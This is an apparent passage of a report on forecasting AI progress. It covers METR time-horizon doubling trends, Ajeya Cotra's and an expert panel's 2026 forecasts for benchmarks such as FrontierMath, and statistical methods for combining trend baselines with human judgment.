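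That is reassuring for estimating how fast AI is improving, but less so for forecasting a particular horizon. A 10% change in a seven-month doubling time changes a 13-month forecast by about 15% at most. An error in the starting horizon causes an equal percentage error in the forecast.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon crossed this easier range as it rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to nearly two hours with o3, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain fast growth after o3, because o3's horizon was already above that range.

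### Seven months, four months or three

METR's first paper gave a long-run doubling time of seven months, but a doubling time of 143 days for models released in 2024. o3 also lay significantly above the long-run trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) still gave seven months as the main figure and mentioned four months for 2024 as a possibility.

In January 2026, METR updated its tasks, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. METR had originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post written shortly after the update, the doubling time on the updated tasks was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

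To turn these into forecasts for the end of 2026, a forecaster in January could start from Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours. Anthropic had released it in late November 2025, about 13.2 months before the end of 2026. With a doubling time of *d* months, the forecast is

4.82 × 2^(13.2/d) hours.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
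|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 18 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold | 47 hours |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold | 102 hours |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 61 hours |

Every row except the last was available in January. Moving from the first row to the second raises the forecast by 29 hours, yet a forecaster can truthfully call both numbers trend extrapolation. If a planner raised a sales forecast by the same proportion, the company's records would show a very large adjustment, but here the choice of which models to leave out hides it.

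Choosing the shorter window is reasonable if there is good reason to think the older data no longer apply, and in this case there was some. Progress also sped up in early 2024 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from dozens of other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the change in METR's data was a fluke of a few models. A plausible cause was that companies had begun to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The case for using only 2025 data was weaker because it meant dropping even more data.

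*METR Time Horizons* uses the same cause to argue for a forecast below the recent trend. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly only while it took up a small share of computing budgets. The author therefore expected growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to doubling every seven months. METR's November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for forecasting below the trend over a longer range. In their model, horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so horizons will grow more slowly if companies can't keep expanding their computing at the same rate. Using OpenAI's own projection of its computing, they find that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The model assumes there is no feedback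 loop in which AI speeds up AI research without more computing, but much of the disagreement about the next few years is about that loop.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast in January

Ajeya Cotra registered her 2026 forecasts on January 14, having mostly overestimated benchmark scores the year before. In Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

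Cotra later explained her median. She estimated that the trend for 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which agrees with the 18 hours in the table, and she raised the figure to 24 because she knew the recent trend might be faster. This is a judgmental adjustment in the strict sense, because she saw a baseline and gave a reason for changing it.

The reason, however, was uncertainty about the window, not knowledge from outside the data. Cotra's 24-hour forecast implies a doubling time of 5.7 months from Opus 4.5's horizon, which is between the two trends and closer to the slow one. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours implies a doubling time of 4.3 months. The plain four-month trend therefore lay outside her 60% interval, which seems too narrow given how well supported that trend was.

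Uncertainty about the starting figure made forecasts less certain than either trend suggested. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors reported having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With the same slope, the seven-month trend reaches 13 hours by the end of 2026 if it starts from 3.5 hours, and 24 hours, Cotra's median, if it starts from 6.5.

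### One high measurement

In February, METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The four-month trend would have predicted 7.4 hours and the seven-month trend 6.2.

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in March that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess in Planned Obsolescence was a time horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, assuming anyone could measure it.

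The higher starting point from the new measurement accounts for a little less than half of that increase, in proportional terms. If Cotra had kept her implied doubling time of 5.7 months and restarted it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, she would have forecast about 45 hours. Getting from 45 to 100 hours also requires a shorter doubling time, of about 3.5 months, and this change of slope accounts for the rest.

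The measurement was a shaky basis for either change. Its 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and 12 hours was also well inside the interval for Opus 4.5. (The two models' errors are correlated, so METR can compare them somewhat more precisely than the intervals suggest.) In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) showed how much the figure depended on details:

- The test set has about 230 tasks, and some are public. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 40%. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%.
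- The drop came almost entirely from the machine learning tasks in RE-Bench. On two of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time where Opus 4.5 had succeeded in none or a quarter of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, and the steeper curve crossed 50% sooner.

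METR had also just corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

The private-task figure of just over 7 hours is close to what the four-month trend predicted. Had METR reported that number, extrapolating from it at Cotra's January doubling time would have given 27 hours by the end of the year, almost the same as her original forecast. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed something similar in the 80% horizon, which expert panels have also tried to forecast. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was close to the trend line for earlier models, so the jump appeared mainly in the 50% figure.

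In its note, METR describes the RE-Bench scores as apparently legitimate, and it didn't conclude that the jump was false. Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But any error in a result like this affects a forecast twice if the forecaster uses the result both as a new starting point and as proof of a faster trend.

Cotra had other evidence, and she told readers not to take the 12 hours literally. Of the 19 tasks in the set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the test set, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler for the programming language C, which would each take a person weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, but the trend line did not reflect them.

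Cotra also argued that the horizon could grow faster than exponentially if agents could share the work on long projects, an argument she credits to her METR colleague Tom Cunningham. Nobody can usefully divide the debugging of one small program among five people, but a project lasting months mostly consists of shorter pieces of work. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces and hand them on to each other, they might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

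### An outcome on different tasks

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded January set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Almost all of Cotra's January range was above that limit, so METR could never have used the original tasks to settle whether she was right.

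In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Taken at face value, 27 hours is slightly above Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess, which would mean that her first adjustment to the trend was very good and her second was much too large.

A time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision than for software, and even software tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in difficulty for AI. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans equally long, the same model will get a shorter horizon on the new set. One clean solution would be to compare forecasts with a horizon on the old tasks, but METR can no longer measure that reliably. Another would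 be to test the same models on both sets and convert one scale into the other.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so if the best models reached 27 hours on the new scale in November 2026, the best models a year earlier should have been at about 2.7 hours. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had scored 4.82 hours on the old scale. If the difference between those two figures comes from the tasks, 27 hours on the new scale is equivalent to about 49 hours on the old one, which Cotra was forecasting.

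| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | If the outcome is 27 hours | If the outcome is 49 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | 18 | 1.5 times too low | 2.7 times too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 1.1 times too low | 2 times too low |
| Four-month trend | 47 | 1.8 times too high | about right |
| Cotra, March | over 100 | at least 3.7 times too high | at least 2.1 times too high |

The second version isn't necessarily the true result, because Opus 4.5's confidence interval easily includes 2.7 hours, so the two scales may not differ at all, and METR may have fitted the 3.6 months over a longer period than one year. The table does show that the most accurate forecast changes with the conversion. The January adjustment is more accurate than the four-month trend in one column and much less accurate in the other. Only the March guess is too high in both, though METR could still report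 a longer horizon before the year ends.

Cotra anticipated this problem in January, when she wrote that METR would have to make new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon and that this would change the mix of tasks somewhat, though she chose not to think too hard about it. Her March guess was about the sort of tasks in the existing set, so it is even harder to check against the new set.

The new report also gives much weaker results for work without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecast that agents would manage 24-hour tasks "in general" would therefore have been wrong, but a forecast about software with automatic tests could have been right.

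### AI 2027 and the case for a steeper curve

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted time horizons well above the seven-month trend. It expected each doubling to take less time than the one before, for two reasons. AI systems would increasingly do AI research, which would speed up the development of their successors. And a system that could do anything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

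The author of METR's note on limitations considers the second argument a good one but warns that everything depends on how fast the doublings shorten. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months,

and the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the same point is 80 months away, and with no shortening it never comes. In the AI Futures Project's own model, changing this one setting can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

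Past data provide little basis for choosing how much each doubling time should shorten, if at all. Starting from Opus 4.5, a constant four-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 47 hours at the end of 2026, and doubling times that shorten by 10% each time give 67 hours. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so it would be hard to distinguish these forecasts with a year of measurements. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months lies between the earlier four-month and three-month figures, so it is not evidence of shortening.

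Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. For each quantity, they estimated how fast it had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so what the scenario expected in 12 months took about 18. In July they raised the figure to about 75% based on newer data, but called the analysis preliminary.

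Averaging the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors considered this method a worse guide. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. The effect of AI on the speed of software research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its level at the start of 2025, rather than because progress was slow.

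The scenario's pace was above trend, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that progress fell below trend. Judging the departure from trend requires the forecast that would have been made without it, which can be estimated for the time horizon. The best 80% horizon in spring 2025 was o3's, at 20 minutes. Extending it to the end of 2025 gives 46 minutes with a seven-month doubling time and 87 minutes with a four-month one. The curve on the scenario's graph reached about 4 hours, as a commenter noted in August 2025 in the discussion of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In its March analysis, METR put even Opus 4.6, released five weeks into 2026, at only a little over an hour, so either trend would have been far closer than the graph.

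However, Lifland and Kokotajlo had drawn the wrong curve on the graph. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown there, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario, so that run was close. Most readers had only the graph, so it seems fair to judge the published forecast by the first figure and the model by the second.

METR provided evidence for the first reason in November 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative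 evidence, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the scenario is badly wrong about real work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times longer than those OpenAI and Google found for tasks inside their own companies. Much of that gap must come from comparing tidy test problems with messy jobs, so the gap is weak evidence on whether the scenario is wrong about METR's trend. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict is more relevant to the rate of growth.

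### Reasons, windows and noise

The upward departure from the trend in *AI 2027* rested on extra information, in the sense used for sales forecasts, because a line fitted to past horizons can't reflect a change in the research process that is only beginning. *AI 2027* seems to have been right about the mechanism but too early about its effects, at least in its published curve. The predicted slowdowns in reinforcement learning and computing power also rested on causes outside the trend. The slowdown in reinforcement learning could still arrive in 2027, and the one in computing power may be years away, but a forecaster can watch for both.

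Cotra raised her forecast from 18 hours to 24 as a compromise between the trends from two windows. This was sensible when neither window was clearly right, though she could have shown her reasoning more openly by giving each trend a probability. With equal weight on the seven-month and four-month trends, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 29 hours. Her increase to over 100 hours was based on both real news about long projects and one very noisy measurement. The news was a better reason to raise the forecast than to choose that particular number.

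## Expert panel forecasts of FrontierMath and other benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

Cotra's first forecast for 2026 was a compromise between a slow trend and a fast one. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) faced the same choice. The Forecasting Research Institute, which scored the 2022 tournament, launched LEAP in June 2025 and surveys it every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

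For most numerical questions, panelists forecast a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and write down their reasons. The institute scores the median by its absolute error. For the 75th percentile, a forecast that is too low is penalized three times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. For the 25th percentile, a forecast that is too high is penalized three times as much. Panelists can therefore expect their best score if they report what they believe.

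### What the FrontierMath question displayed

In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast the highest score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The question text gave one current score, 19% for OpenAI's o4-mini as of April 16, 2025. It also listed the older o3-mini's March scores on each of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. From these, panelists could calculate an overall score of about 9% by weighting each level by its share of the problems. The question also linked to Epoch AI's chart of past results. Panelists could type in their forecasts or drag points on a time-series chart.

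The published survey question included no fitted trend for panelists to adjust. They had the latest score and easy access to earlier ones, so some may have extrapolated a trend themselves.

The table compares the panelists' forecasts with simple rules. The trend rows were calculated for this report from the 19% score and an earlier best score of 1.03%, dated June 2024. No panelist saw them. Two of the rows also include the months without a new record up to the end of July 2025.

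| Forecast from summer 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| No change | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Straight line to the April record | 34% | 77% | over 100% |
| Straight line, counting the wait | 26% | 59% | over 100% |
| Log-odds line to the April record | 77% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
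| Log-odds line, counting the wait | 44% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Superforecasters made much the same predictions as the experts. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median expert forecast was about 10 points too low and the median public forecast 14, while a no-change forecast would have been 22 points too low. The outcome was just inside the typical expert's 50% interval (23% to 41%) and outside the public's (20% to 35%).

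The experts' forecasts for the first date were reasonably good, and better than those from two of the four trend lines. Their later forecasts look much worse.

### A score of 94% on a corrected test

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that the best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure, and 94% by September 2026. The later score is already far above the median expert's forecast for 2030.

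But the two scores come from different versions of the test. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that 123 problems were corrected and 5 removed in the part of the benchmark that the panel had forecast. That day's issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board on the new version, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leading at 87%. A record of 94% on the corrected test three months later is plausible.

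Under the panel's rules, if Epoch AI changed the existing problems, the institute would commission a test on the version from April 2025. Nobody knows how high a perfect model would score on that version. It had 300 problems, 128 of them flawed, so the maximum score was 57% if no model could get credit for a flawed problem. The maximum can't have been much lower, because an October 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once. If the maximum was near 57%, the median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030 was impossible on the test that the question specified.

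The correction could also account for much of the apparent jump. A model that scored 40.7% on the original test by solving only sound problems would have solved 71% of the sound ones. In that extreme case, the best models improved to 94% in nine months from 71% rather than from 41%. Todd is still right that AI became good at these problems years before most panelists expected, but the panelists were forecasting scores on the original test, and the 94% is a score on the corrected one.

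He also seems to have misdated his own forecast. He gives it as 32% by the end of 2026, but the survey asked about January 1, 2026, not the end of that year. He describes himself as more optimistic than most panelists, which would be odd if he expected the experts' 2025 score a year later than they did. He probably meant the end of 2025, in which case his forecast was about 9 points too low.

### From past scores to a forecast

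Some panelists with high forecasts started from the benchmark's own history. One estimated that scores were rising about 5 points every couple of months and expected the pace to increase as they approached 50%. Murphy and colleagues note that the actual pace was slightly slower. Even so, adding 5 points every two months to 19%, with no acceleration, gives 40% at the end of 2025, which is almost exactly the outcome. The same panelist pointed out that only Epoch AI's own tests would count and that o3 or o4-mini might already exceed 30% with enough computing power. Distinguishing Epoch AI's tests from other results would have helped the AI Digest respondents who started from OpenAI's figure for o3.

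Another panelist drew on the history of other benchmarks. The best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, so the panelist thought it plausible that the best score on FrontierMath would rise from 19% to between 70% and 80%, or higher, by 2028.

Panelists with low forecasts wrote more about obstacles. They said that good mathematical training data was scarce, that AI companies might not care about this benchmark, and that its creators had meant it to test the limits of human ability. Any of these could be a good reason to forecast below a trend. But the published excerpts don't include estimates of how much each obstacle should slow progress, so it is hard to tell why scarce data would justify a forecast of 38% rather than 60%.

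Panelists drew opposite conclusions from the S-curve. One predicted faster progress through the middle of the scale, while several others thought AI was already approaching the flat end of its curve. The benchmark's scores, at 19%, gave little support for the second view, which must have rested on beliefs about AI in general.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His first example is the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He checked what the terms meant, and whether the institute had calculated the starting figure of 0.27% sensibly and would calculate the final figure the same way. He then read about the industry and settled on a doubling every year. Finally, he did a *pre-mortem*, imagining that the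 forecast had failed and asking why. A crash might lead to tighter regulation, or Tesla might suddenly turn many of its existing cars into robotaxis.

Mayland's medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. These are 0.27% doubled three times and six times, so he considered all those reasons to depart from the trend but did not adjust it. The median expert expected 7% in 2027. Another panelist had noted that Waymo, the largest operator, grew about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025, a rate that would take the share past 100% in three years. Mayland therefore used his judgment mainly to choose the growth rate.

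His second example shows how much a question's resolution rules can matter. The panel asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published. Todd gave 7% and now calls that "woefully off", since AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. But he adds that formal validation could take several years, and by Mayland's reading, that solution can't count before September 2028. Todd's 7% would then be a good forecast of how the question resolves, even though he badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

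### LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% time horizon

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on problems from programming contests. In the paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

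Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. This may not conflict with the 33% figure, because another model may have solved three more problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the test has 15 problems, so 33% would mean five solved and 53% would mean eight.

With so few problems, each one is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 means about two solved problems. According to the same comment, no model had solved more than one when the panel answered. The test's developers also keep replacing the problems, and the question counts the best score on any set, so each new set is another chance for an unusually high result. The panel therefore had reason to forecast higher than the best model's expected score on a single set. A log-odds trend would not have helped, because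 the log-odds of a 0% score are undefined.

The panel made its time-horizon forecasts later, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It predicted the length of the longest METR tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Todd's account agrees, except that it dates this result to April. His own forecast was 6 hours, and in October he considered it on track.

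His general conclusion that superforecasters underestimated progress most doesn't fit these two comparisons with the experts. The two groups' forecasts were level on FrontierMath, and the superforecasters' forecast for the time horizon was very slightly higher.

The fitted trends were public by then, so the time-horizon forecasts can be compared with them. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. The median expert's forecast matches the seven-month trend, which was METR's original estimate, and Todd's is close to the four-month trend. Three months before these forecasts, METR had revised its estimate of the doubling time for recent models to about four months. The median doesn't show how the experts arrived at their forecasts.

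### Halfway between two trends

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older rate, so he often forecast halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further.

Whether a compromise is a mistake depends on the error measure and on how likely each trend seems. Suppose a panelist gives the 6.4-hour trend a 60% chance and the 3.4-hour trend 40%. A compromise of 5 hours has an expected absolute error of

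0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.48 hours,

while forecasting 6.4 hours has an expected error of 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.20. For squared error the order reverses, with 2.2 for the compromise and 3.6 for the fast trend. The panel's rule for medians uses absolute error, so this panelist should put the median at the fast trend and the 25th percentile at the slow one. (In practice each trend is uncertain, which pulls the best median back somewhat towards the middle.) At exactly even odds, every forecast between the two trends has the same expected absolute error.

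So a forecaster who thought the fast trend no more likely than the slow one made no mistake by choosing the midpoint. Todd doesn't say what odds he gave the fast trend. Several low forecasts in a row also don't prove that choosing the midpoint was a bad policy, since they all depend on the same guess about the pace of AI.

What a compromise does require is regular revision, and the evidence came in slowly. After *t* months, the four-month trend is ahead of the seven-month trend by a factor of

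2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7),

which reaches 2 only after about nine months. METR's error bars were about that wide, so time horizons alone could hardly have separated the two trends before the end of 2025. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by then. His 6-hour forecast supports this, though it is only one benchmark.

### Percentage points and proportional growth

Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. He now says a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. People in the experiments on exponential growth also added where they should have multiplied.

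Todd's rule that scores double at a steady rate works only for low scores. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by 6, which is a much larger step on the log-odds scale. A forecaster who relied on the rule would soon be forecasting too high.

The choice of scale made a large difference on FrontierMath, but the first outcome didn't clearly favour either one. For the end of 2025, the straight lines gave 26% and 34%, the log-odds lines gave 44% and 77%, and the outcome was between 34% and 44%. For the end of 2027, the straight lines give 59% and 77%, while both log-odds lines are close to 100%. The median expert forecast 55%, near the lower straight line, as if many panelists had added points. But adding points can't explain the 75% forecast for 2030, because even the slower straight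 line passes 100% by then. The experts must also have expected progress to slow or hit a ceiling.

### Whether caution was reasonable

In the summer of 2025 there were good reasons to distrust FrontierMath's recent trend. The history covered only about a year. The first score, 1.03%, represented just three correct answers on the about 290 problems Epoch AI kept for its private tests. Nobody had set a new record since April, and the two log-odds lines gave forecasts 33 points apart for a date five months away.

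Well-informed people who studied the fast trend also stayed cautious. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a reasonable case that the year's results supported extending METR's fast trend. But its author gave more weight to the absence of unusually rapid progress in 2025, and became more doubtful that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that several models in a row, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, then exceeded expectations.

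Doubt about a short trend is a better defense of the panel's low median than of its ranges, because it is a reason to allow for many outcomes, including the trend continuing. For the end of 2027, the typical expert gave an even chance to scores between 38% and 70%, and only a one-in-four chance to anything higher. Three of the four trend lines in the table are above 70%. A cautious panelist could have kept the median at 55% and raised the 75th percentile to 90%.

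By April 2026 the same defence was much weaker. The fast trend in time horizons had lasted about two years, and METR had measured it on a larger set of tasks. A panelist could still reasonably expect reinforcement learning to slow down, or METR to run out of tasks hard enough to measure a longer horizon. But a forecast of 3.4 hours required growth to fall back to the old rate almost at once.

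## Ways to combine a trend baseline with judgment, worked through for a benchmark

Researchers have tested several ways of combining a statistical forecast with a person's judgment, mostly on sales, prices and company finances. Someone with a trend line for a benchmark can use these methods too, although some need far more past forecasts than any benchmark forecaster has.

### Averaging the model and the person

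The simplest method is to average the trend forecast and the judgmental forecast. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared simple models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination did better than either alone in all five, and on average it explained 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. They proposed equal weights as a rule of thumb.

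Averaging helps because a model and a manager often miss for different reasons, so their errors partly cancel. If both are unbiased and equally accurate, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has a squared error of

(1 + ρ)/2

times that of either forecast. With unrelated errors, that halves the squared error. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts it by only 10%.

A manager who has seen the model's forecast will tend to share its errors. Fildes and colleagues point out that the planners in their four companies had seen the software's forecast before making their own, so averaging the software's forecast with the final one only halves every adjustment. A benchmark forecaster can avoid this by writing down their own estimate before looking at the trend line.

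Weights estimated from past errors can easily do worse than equal weights. *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) compared the two on a company's cash-flow forecasts. When the experts' forecasts were combined with one of two statistical forecasts, the weights that had worked best in the past gave squared errors 13% and 20% higher than equal weights did. The relative accuracy of the experts and the models kept changing, so the estimated weights were soon out of date.

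### When half an adjustment is better

The number *k*, which measures how much of the adjustments turned out to be needed, also shows when halving them pays. If a forecaster applies only a fraction *s* of each adjustment, the average squared error changes by

(s² − 2sk) E[a²].

The full adjustment (*s* = 1) changes the expected squared error by (1 − 2*k*)E[*a*²], and half the adjustment by (¼ − *k*)E[*a*²]. Half the adjustment is therefore better than no adjustment if *k* is above ¼, and better than the full adjustment if *k* is below ¾. The table gives the change in squared error as a multiple of E[*a*²], so negative numbers are improvements.

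| *k* | Full adjustment | Half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 0.25 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.75 |

The planner whose four adjustments did not improve accuracy had a *k* of one half. Halving the adjustments would have cut the sum of squared errors from 200 to 100.

Halving the adjustments is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know their *k*. It brings three quarters of the possible gain if the adjustments are the right size on average, and does a quarter of the damage of adjusting in full if they are worthless.

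When the person and the baseline are equally accurate, *k* is one half. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average is more accurate than either forecast as long as neither has a typical error more than 1.73 times the other's. A fairly poor forecaster can therefore improve a good trend line, provided the errors really are unrelated.

Fildes and colleagues tested halving on the most recent fifth of their company data. The table gives mean percentage errors, with medians in brackets.

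| Forecasts | Baseline | Half the adjustment | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% (21.0%) | 38.1% (18.1%) | 42.5% (21.7%) |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% (19.2%) | 49.3% (16.9%) | 29.8% (18.3%) |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% (26.1%) | 38.5% (31.1%) | 47.7% (41.8%) |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% (28.0%) | 27.8% (23.2%) | 23.6% (19.4%) |

Halving the adjustments gave the lowest median error for the manufacturers, but never the lowest mean. That is worse than expected, because the estimated fraction of the adjustment to keep was between ¼ and ¾ for every group of forecasts except those the manufacturers had lowered. However, the ¼-to-¾ rule applies to squared error, and percentage errors favour downward adjustments.

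The 49.3% is also suspicious. For any single case, the error from making half the adjustment can't exceed the average of the errors from making none of it and all of it, so the mean error should be at most 41.2%. Fildes and colleagues left out extreme errors before averaging, and they may have dropped different cases for each method.

### Correcting a habitual bias

Some forecasters are consistently too low, or consistently exaggerate differences. The economist Henri Theil proposed a correction in 1966. Using past cases, an analyst fits the line

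outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast

and passes each new forecast through it. If β₀ is 5 and β₁ is 0.8, a forecast of 50 becomes 45.

The method comes from splitting the mean squared error into three parts:

(μ_A − μ_F)² + (σ_F − ρσ_A)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_A².

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the actual values (A) and forecasts (F), and ρ is the correlation between them. The first part comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and the second from forecasts that vary too much or too little. The correction removes both, but no straight-line correction can remove the third part.

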